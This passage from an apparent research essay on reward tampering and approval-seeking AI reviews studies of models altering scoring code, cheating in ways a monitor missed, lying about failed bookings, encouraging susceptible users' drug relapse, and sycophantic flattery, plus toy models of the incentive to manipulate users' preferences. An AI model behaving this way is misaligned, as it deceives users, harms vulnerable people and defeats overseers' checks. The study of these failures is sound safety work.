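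The last part of this argument is the weakest. An agent would take everyone's food to guard a memory cell only if it valued any reduction in risk, however small, above everything else. A trained system with mixed motives might stop at a locked room and a backup generator. But it would still have a reason to keep people away from the switch, and its goal would give it no reason to look after them.

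### How much of this applies to language models

Several of the six assumptions fail for today's language models. A chatbot whose concerns end with the conversation has little time to benefit from experiments, and no publicly available model could hold off everyone who wanted to shut it down. A more basic mismatch is that the agent in the theory sees its reward while it acts, but a deployed language model usually doesn't receive any.

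Cohen replies that "reward" can be any observation the system treats as evidence about its goal, such as the score in a video game or a user typing "perfect, that's great". The system could interfere with those observations. This seems right, but it leaves open which observations a particular model treats this way. Turner also objects that training needn't make reward the goal. Cohen responds by asking how a system could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. This is persuasive for a system that gets high reward in every situation, including those where tampering would yield the most reward. But a model could be superb at the tasks it was trained on without getting high reward in every situation.

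The third assumption looks more plausible for language models than for a chess program, because language models have read about graders and reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested how much such beliefs matter, using two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run. One copy learned from invented documents that graders reward a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Later versions increasingly followed the style they had been taught that graders reward, while their preference for the other authorities stayed near zero.

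In one test, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The training run had focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. Following a grader's preferences is also different from taking control of the grader. Still, the result suggests that models can sometimes treat the source of their score as separate from what users ask for.

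Other experiments come closer to tampering. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes tests in which o3 sometimes altered the scoring software or looked up the answer used to check its work. METR detected cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where the model could see the whole scoring program. After o3 made one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. o3 wasn't rewarded for its scores in these tests, so METR infers that it learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over. The cheating could come from a desire for high scores or from a habit that persists without reward.

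The problem has persisted since o3. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites developers' own reports of similar cheating in recent frontier models. In that paper, penalties stopped the cheating that a monitor could detect, but the models still learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed.

To isolate the effect of controlling the reward, Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models on a task under three conditions. In the first, the models graded their own work and the grade was the reward. In the second, they still graded themselves, but an outside measure set the reward. In the third, the outside measure set the reward and the models did not grade themselves. When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, set its own reward for summarising news articles, the reward rose to about 0.95 while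 the quality score was about 0.05. In the third condition, both were about 0.20.

Some of that inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when the grades didn't affect the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they set it. The gap was much smaller, at about 0.20, for judging whether film reviews were positive, so the effect was worst where quality was hardest to define, and approval is also hard to define. But Africa and Ting built the shortcut into the task, and the model only had to write down a high grade to use it. Their experiment shows that training will strengthen tampering once a model does it, but not that a model would look for the opportunity.

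Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models on a text version of a game about watering tomatoes, where the agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of real watering. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both. The researchers hadn't told the models what the game was for, so some of the gap between GPT-5-mini's two scores may reflect confusion about the task.

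### If the goal is the judgement itself

An AI that cared about a user's actual opinion would have no use for a false record of it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this view in reply to Ring and Orseau. An agent that values things in its model of the world, instead of its observations, can foresee that altering its observations with their delusion box would leave those things unchanged. If it had to choose between pleasing the user and writing "pleased" in the database, it would predict that only the first leads to a pleased user. The paper concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but notes that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

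I think this reply succeeds against tampering with the record.

It is less clear how developers would produce an agent that cares about the user's opinion rather than the number that records it. A thumbs up is consistent with either goal, and Cohen and his co-authors argue that no observation can rule out that the reward was for the number. The agent would therefore need a strong prior that the reward was for the user's opinion. Language models might get this prior from the text they are trained on, but nobody has shown that it would survive heavy training on scores.

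Such an agent might also stop its developers from changing a goal they had come to regret, just as the agent in the grid avoided the user so it could keep collecting rocks.

An agent that won't falsify the record may still manipulate the user. If its goal is her approval, it can succeed by changing her judgement, because approval it has manipulated her into giving still counts. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent treats her reactions only as evidence about what she wants, and her wishes as something it can't influence. Manipulating her would then spoil the evidence, although the agent might still interrogate her to get more of it.

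## Why such a goal rewards changing the people who respond

An assistant that wants a user's actual approval can get it by giving her better answers or by changing her so that she approves of answers she would once have disliked. It has no reason to prefer giving better answers unless that is easier.

### When changing someone pays

Suppose the assistant deals with the user in rounds, and she gives each round between 0 and 1 of approval. Serving her as she is earns 0.6 a round, because some of what she wants is hard to provide. The assistant could instead spend one round changing her, say by persuading the baker from the earlier example that frank criticism is mere negativity. She dislikes the argument and gives that round 0.3. Afterwards she is easier to please and gives 0.9 a round. Over T rounds the totals are:

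- serving her as she is: 0.6T
- changing her first: 0.3 + 0.9(T − 1)

After two rounds the totals are equal, at 1.2 each. After three rounds, changing her gives a total of 2.1, compared with 1.8 for leaving her as she is. After a hundred, the totals are 89.4 and 60. The assistant takes the loss once and gains in every later round, so a small lasting gain can justify a large initial loss if the goal covers enough time.

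Making the assistant care less about the future does little to remove the incentive. If it discounts later rounds by a factor γ and the rounds go on indefinitely, changing her is the better strategy whenever γ is above 0.5. An assistant that gave each round only 51 percent of the weight of the one before would still change her.

Serving her better helps more, but it mostly delays the problem. If honest service brought a reward of 0.85 a round, changing her would produce a higher total only after twelve rounds. The incentive to change her disappears only if honest service brings at least as much reward as she would give after being changed.

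The user's tastes help determine the assistant's score, and the assistant's actions affect those tastes. The goal can therefore reward changing them even if the assistant has no hostility towards the user, or even a concept of manipulation.

### Systems that look one round ahead

An assistant that cares only about the current round compares 0.6 with 0.3 and does not try to change the user. Researchers call such a system myopic, and building myopic systems seems like an easy safeguard. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how well it works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

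Krueger and his co-authors use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its readers. It might shift their interests towards something predictable, or drive away readers whose clicks are hard to guess. Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't. Making the recommender myopic, so that it optimises only its immediate reward, hides the incentive to change readers but doesn't remove it.

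Selection between versions can bring back the incentive to change the user. Suppose a company runs many copies of a myopic assistant, and a few have by chance picked up the habit of spending the first round changing the user. Over ten rounds, those copies have an average score of 0.84, and the others 0.6. If the company copies the best performers over those ten rounds and discards the worst, the habit can spread even though no copy planned beyond its current round. Each copy's own training discourages the habit, because the first round scores badly, so the outcome depends on whether training or selection has the stronger effect.

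Krueger and colleagues built a small game to test whether an agent would give up immediate reward for future reward. In each round the agent cooperates or defects against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, which is the desired result in this test. Ordinary learning algorithms did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, agents then often cooperated.

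This happened even when selection followed every round, so a longer period of comparison can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to be in good situations and selection favors them as a result. They also ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with no weight on the future and no selection between versions. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. A system can therefore act as if the future mattered even when its developer sets the future's weight to zero.

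In a toy simulation of a news recommender, selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with learners that were more than 60 percent accurate, so a test on weaker systems would have missed it. The simulation assumed that showing people an article always makes them more interested in its topic. It shows that selection can amplify such drift, but not how real readers respond.

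One countermeasure, context swapping, rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that none benefits from the later effects of its own actions. It worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender. A developer that chose between chatbot versions by how many users came back after a month would be applying the same kind of selection, and might not notice what it had selected for.

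### A recommender that moves its audience

Some developers train recommender systems to maximise engagement over a long period, which makes the systems plan ahead. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more material that suits them, or people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. A system that plans ahead gains engagement by moving users towards the tastes that are easier to satisfy.

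The paper represents a user's preferences u and each item of content x as lists of numbers. An item's value to the user is the product uᵀx, which is larger when the item matches her preferences better. The usual measure of engagement uses her preferences at the moment she clicks, so a recommender could completely overwrite her preferences and still score well, as long as it then showed her items that matched the new ones.

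To detect this, the researchers scored the same recommendations twice more, once by the preferences the user started with and once by those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the changes under random recommendations natural preference shifts. They ran the comparison on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
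|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with all three scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner scored easily the best of the three on the usual measure, but the recommendations it ended up making had slightly negative value by the users' initial preferences. The one-step recommender also changed users' preferences a lot, even though it had no incentive to do so, which is another reason not to rely on myopia. Adding the other two scores to the planner's objective reduced its engagement by about 30 percent but kept its recommendations valuable by the users' initial preferences.

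These numbers come from a simulation that the researchers deliberately made exploitable. Simulated users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, so steering users towards those tastes increased the recommender's reward. The users' preferences also drifted towards whatever was convenient. The simulation left out people's beliefs about the world, which also shape their tastes in real life. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate people in practice.

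### Which version of the person keeps the score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends the analysis from recommenders to AI systems in general. The standard model of a decision-making agent has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", which is anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state as well as the world, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The same event can therefore have a different value under each cognitive state.

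In the paper's example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate the exposure at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. If each round is scored by Bob's view at the time, exposing him is the best policy over any period longer than two rounds. The unconverted Bob would want the AI never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would want the AI always to show it. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every version of a person that could come about.

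A theorem shows that this incentive requires little more than the possibility of making someone permanently easier to please. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states, a particular action moves her from the first to the second, and nothing can move her back. If the AI can get a higher average reward per round after the change than the best average it can get without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes her. Any positive margin is enough, and for the baker it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The theorem describes optimal plans in a small world without chance events, so it doesn't establish that a trained system would find such a plan.

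Shortening the planning period isn't always safer. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

So the choice of judge matters more than the length of the plan. For the baker over ten rounds, the totals are:

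| Whose judgement scores each round | Serve her as she is | Change her first |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Hers at the end, looking back | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Hers at the start | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The middle row depends on the changed baker looking back on the first round as warmly as on the rest. Scoring by her final judgement is then the worst of the three, because changing her scores higher than leaving her unchanged, even over a single round. According to the paper, ordinary RLHF is close to this version. Raters compare answers after reading them, so flattery, an authoritative tone or an omission in an answer can influence them before they judge it.

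### Keeping the original judgement

Scoring by the baker's original judgement removes the gain from changing her. Before the change, she would have given only 0.3 to each round of the flattery she now enjoys, so changing her halves the total.

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proposed this remedy for a much more powerful system. He first defined a goal as the average of how much each human values what happens, and observed that an AI with this goal would have a motive to change people's values to make them easier to satisfy. He therefore replaced people's future values in the formula with the values they hold when the AI begins to act. He also fixed the list of people at that moment, because otherwise the AI could raise the average by creating new humans who were easier to please.

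The same pattern appears when the agent is its own evaluator. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents "hedonistic" if they judge the future by the utility function they will have then, and finds that this promotes self-modification. Judging the future by their current utility function removes the incentive to do so, as it did in the designs by Everitt and colleagues.

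If the AI keeps using people's original judgement, they lose the freedom to change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie approves of while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI recorded his judgement, and later gave up those beliefs on his own, the AI would have a reason to lead him back to them.

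Scoring outcomes by a person's original judgements can even favour changing that person. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. An AI that scored outcomes by this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every round at −10 once he was a poet.

Hibbard considers updating the record from time to time as a compromise. People's values develop and children are born, so an AI that never updated would end up serving a population that no longer existed. But he sees risks in letting the AI's goal change with the people it influences. If the AI has altered people as a side effect of its work, each update makes the alteration the new standard, because someone like Bob, once converted, would ask to stay converted.

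### Disputes about legitimate influence

Another compromise is to score the AI by the judgement people would have reached without it. This allows people's judgement to develop in ordinary ways, but someone has to define "without the AI". For a recommender, random recommendations roughly approximate its absence. If a superintelligence had run the world for a century, nobody could check a claim about how people would have developed without it, and people born during that century would have no earlier judgement to use instead.

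This version also rules out influence that people want. A teacher changes what a student enjoys, and a good therapist changes what a patient wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that the influence in its example can look desirable if the story changes but the mathematics doesn't. Bob's numbers would also fit a student who hates a demanding course at first and is later grateful for it. The ratings are the same in both cases, so an AI can't use them to tell the cases apart.

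The paper's opening case is harder to judge. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food, but later she asks it to ignore that and order her a takeaway. An assistant whose goal was her future satisfaction might have achieved it more easily by soothing her worries about her health than by continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice ends up sincerely content, but her earlier self would have been horrified. People who prioritize her present wishes and people who prioritize her considered plans will disagree about whether the assistant wronged her, and better measurement won't settle that disagreement.

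The paper compares eight ways of defining the goal and finds that each one either permits influence people would object to or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the AI could then only do nothing. The paper still gives a reason for cautious hope, which is that people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. That seems a fair reason for hope about an assistant that people can correct, but a much weaker one about a system that nobody can correct.

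### Approval as evidence

Daniel Dewey's value learners, like the alternative that Everitt and colleagues describe, treat a person's reactions only as evidence about what she wants. Such an agent keeps a range of candidate utility functions and revises their probabilities as it learns. It values a plan at

Σₕ P(h | plan) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

where h is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and u is one of the candidates. It considers each way events might unfold, asks how probable each candidate would then be, and scores the history accordingly.

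The paper *value learners and wireheading* explains why a value learner gains nothing from ordinary tampering, even though it scores a plan by what it will believe about the goal afterwards. The agent can't alter the rule P(u | h), because the rule is part of the agent's definition and not an object in the world. The rule also determines which events count as evidence.

Whether a value learner leaves people alone therefore depends on that rule. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that the baker wants cheerful answers or frank ones. It is better at being cheerful, so giving her what she wants is worth 0.9 if she wants cheer and 0.5 if she wants frankness. Giving her the wrong kind is worth nothing. If it asks her and she answers truthfully, it expects 0.7. It could instead talk her into saying "cheerful" whatever she really wants. Under a rule that takes every statement at face value,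 that plan is worth 0.9, so the assistant will choose it. Under a rule that recognises when the assistant has caused her answer, the answer carries no information, so the assistant has to guess and expects only 0.45.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out conditions under which agents that learn values have a motive to steer what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has none. A good rule for interpreting evidence about values removes the incentive to manipulate. But the rule has to separate what the baker wants from what the assistant has led her to want, so choosing one means settling the dispute about which influence is legitimate. An AI that picked up its goal by accident in training would have picked up this rule by accident too.

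### Approval of actions

Before acting, Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. This differs from the worrying kind of system, which looks for the action that will cause the most approval afterwards.

Suppose the overseer would rate honest work at 0.6 and a certain subtle manipulation at 0.5, but the manipulation would make her more generous, raising all her later ratings by 0.2. An agent that wants approval would manipulate her, because it would then get a rating of 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it would get for honest work. An approval-directed agent compares both actions using ratings from the overseer in the same state. It chooses honest work, which she would rate higher both before the manipulation (0.6 versus 0.5) and after it (0.8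 versus 0.7).

The baker presumably wouldn't approve now of the assistant using a round to weaken her taste for criticism.

The protection works only to the extent that the overseer understands what the agent is doing. She can't object to manipulation she doesn't recognise, and each small step in a series might look reasonable to her. The agent also does only what looks good both to itself and to her, which limits how far its abilities can exceed hers. Christiano hoped to strengthen overseers as their agents improved, so that the agent never got far ahead.

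A system trained on ratings of single answers might acquire a goal of this kind by luck. But the ratings don't favour that goal over the goal of causing high ratings unless some of the training gives the system a chance to change its raters and penalises it for doing so.

### Removing the incentive without fixing the values

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences are good. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. One of their examples is a person's political views. When their agent evaluates an action, it ignores any effect on its score that passes through the delicate part.

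In one illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as though the person will stay where they are, so it assigns no value to the short route and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short route.

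In the baker example, this method calculates later approval as though her tastes had developed in some default way. The assistant still loses 0.3 in the round it spends changing her, but it gains nothing from the change later. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are special cases of this method, including learning a model of someone's preferences and then freezing it. The calculation needs a simulation or further assumptions, because experiments alone can't reveal path-specific effects over more than one step.

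In the recommender simulation from Krueger's paper, the method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An agent without an incentive to change people can still change them by accident, so this method keeps people safe only if such accidents are usually harmless.

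The ice-cream agent won't push anyone into the river, but its objective gives it no reason to pull anyone out, which matters for survival. An AI indifferent to its effect on people's preferences likewise has no reason to protect those preferences from anything else. The designers also have to list what is delicate. In the recommender test, they protected users' interests but deliberately left the agent free to affect which users stayed. A system built that way may leave everyone's tastes alone and still benefit when hard-to-please people go away.

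### A judge who need not be alive

Several of these protections work by making the AI's score independent of the person's future reactions. The baker's original judgement was made in the past, and an approval-directed agent only needs to estimate what its overseer would say. A good enough model could then stand in for the living person, as with the friend Zoe.

Hibbard's design uses such models explicitly. To score a possible future, the AI takes its model of a person as she was at the start, lets it explore a detailed visualisation of that future, and has it give a rating between 0 and 1. The AI never uses the living person's later opinion. Hibbard still argues that the design would prevent human extinction, because every sane human gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value and the stored models would too.

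That argument has some force, because Hibbard's models evaluate whole futures. If the AI could show them accurately what it had done to the people they represent, they would object to it. But an AI searching through a huge number of possible futures would tend to find the ones its models overrate, including futures that look better in a short visualisation than they would be to live in. Hibbard concedes that his models visualise a future without experiencing it, and he offers no proof that the design avoids all unintended behaviour. Unlike a living person, who can discover the mistake later and complain, a model frozen at the start can't take account of anything the AI doesn't show it.

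The argument fails if the stored judge rates something narrower than a whole future. Someone who presses thumbs-up under an answer is rating only that answer. A system that learned to value that judgement in its original, uncorrupted form could keep a faithful model of the baker and give it excellent, honest advice about bakeries forever. The model would rate only the advice, so its ratings would not fall even if the baker no longer existed.

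## What optimising for approval and engagement has done so far

Today's chatbots and social media feeds provide evidence about how people fare while a system still depends on their reactions. These systems can't work without living users, so nobody can learn from them whether a more powerful system would do without people.

The best-supported finding, and the least surprising, is that systems optimised for approval learn to please people. Decent evidence, mostly from simulated users, suggests they also learn to mislead people when doing so is rewarded. Researchers have done the least to measure whether people change as a result. That question matters most here, because a system that kept humanity alive might keep it in an altered form.

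### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what pleased them at the cost of accuracy or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

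During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the model's memory of users and its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

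A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the main signal's share falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Training now pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

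Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. The company's other test results generally looked good too, but it had no test for sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. Users' approval was therefore both a training signal and a reason to release the update, so their reactions were unlikely to expose a fault in that signal.

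This is the company's own account, and it doesn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It gives good reason to think that approval data can make a widely used product more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how much of the April episode came from that data.

Milder flattery is common in other models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on requests for personal advice. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. This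 selection makes the gap between the models and the forum look larger than it would in an ordinary sample of quarrels. The study also can't show whether training on human ratings caused the flattery, because the models could have picked up agreeableness from the text they learned from before anyone rated their answers.

### When people click on what they don't want

People pay attention to things they dislike as well as things they like, so approval and engagement are different targets, though they are often treated as one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter, whose algorithm at the time ranked posts by predicting user actions such as replying, reposting or lingering.

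In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every post, in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's influence from the user's own choice of whom to follow.

The posts the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) The posts also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when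 the algorithm chooses what they see.

So a system whose goal was clicks could do well while showing people things they would rather not see. Switching the goal to stated approval would remove some of those things. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new selection may have had a larger share of posts that agreed with the reader. The exercise was exploratory and used posts already collected, so nobody knows how people would behave after months on such a feed.

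### Learning to mislead

For most requests, the easiest way for a system to please people is to help them honestly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the exceptions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on feedback like the thumbs-up data that OpenAI added to its training the following year, but with other language models playing the users.

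In each round of training, a chatbot, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to simulated users, who rated it. The researchers trained it towards the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then started the next round with the updated chatbot. The original chatbot had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations they tried.

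In one situation, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approved when it supported them. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds.

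Not all real users of a therapy chatbot would reward that, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users were independent and approved of sensible advice, but a minority were easily led and approved when the chatbot encouraged their harmful plans. Even when only 2 percent of users were easily led, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background it received about each user. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

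Some invented ratings make clear why so small a minority is enough. Suppose independent users rate sensible advice at 0.8 and encouragement at 0.2, while susceptible users rate them at 0.2 and 0.9. The average ratings with 2 percent of users susceptible are:

- sensible advice for everyone: 0.788
- encouragement for everyone: 0.214
- each group gets what it rewards: 0.802

Telling the two groups apart gains very little, but the ratings don't penalise it. An average over all users would barely show the change, and the researchers found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't show it either.

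Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in several situations. In the booking case, though, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead relied more on talking users out of booking, which the filtering model was worse at catching.

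The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and was often willing to deceive users for their own supposed good. Written reasoning can differ from whatever produces an answer, so this doesn't establish a motive. But the chatbot resembles the AI that Redwood Research described, whose idea of helping has shifted to match whatever earns reward.

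The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward the wrong things. The results' relevance therefore depends on how many real users behave the same way. Williams and colleagues argue that a small fraction would be enough, which seems fair given the 2 percent result. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and co-authors, which found that RLHF could lead models to mislead real human raters on factual and programming questions. Those raters were harder to mislead in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can exploit only weaknesses that most people share. A chatbot that remembers its user has much more information to use. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

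### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested competition without susceptible users. They had two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In the version shown here, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each pair.

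Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for harmful content. These are the percentages it flagged before and after the training:

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
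| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten pairs of figures show an increase, although the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. The increases are mostly small. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, represents an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of Qwen's social media posts. Some of the falsehoods were also minor, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78.

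Two results fit poorly with the idea that the models traded honesty for popularity. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive, beating the untrained version only 50.5 percent of the time. Perhaps this kind of fine-tuning makes a model less accurate whether or not the audience rewards the errors.

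El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. So a model can learn to appeal to real people by training on a simulated audience. The comparison measured how appealing the descriptions were, not whether anyone believed a false claim.

### What flattery does to the person who hears it

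Everything so far concerns how the systems behaved. Cheng and colleagues also measured their effect on people, in three experiments with 2,405 American participants.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some talked to a version that approved of how they had acted, and the others to one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, the first group felt more in the right than the second by about one point, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by about half a point. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

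The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received the flattering one. Participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it did not influence their judgement more strongly.

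This comes close to the baker's case, in which a change in the user makes her easier to please later. The flattered participants were surer of themselves and wanted more of the advice that had made them so. But it is unclear how much of the difference flattery caused. The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap could come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured people's intentions right after a single session, and someone who felt vindicated then may well have apologised a few days later.

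### How people rate the conversations that mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in ordinary use. They took 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025 and used another AI model to check them for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or let the AI make personal decisions for them.

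Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Milder cases were more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In some of the worst conversations, users described everyday coincidences as proof that someone was stalking them, and Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

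The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. In another 0.018 percent, users seemed to have done something that didn't reflect their values. Typically they had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

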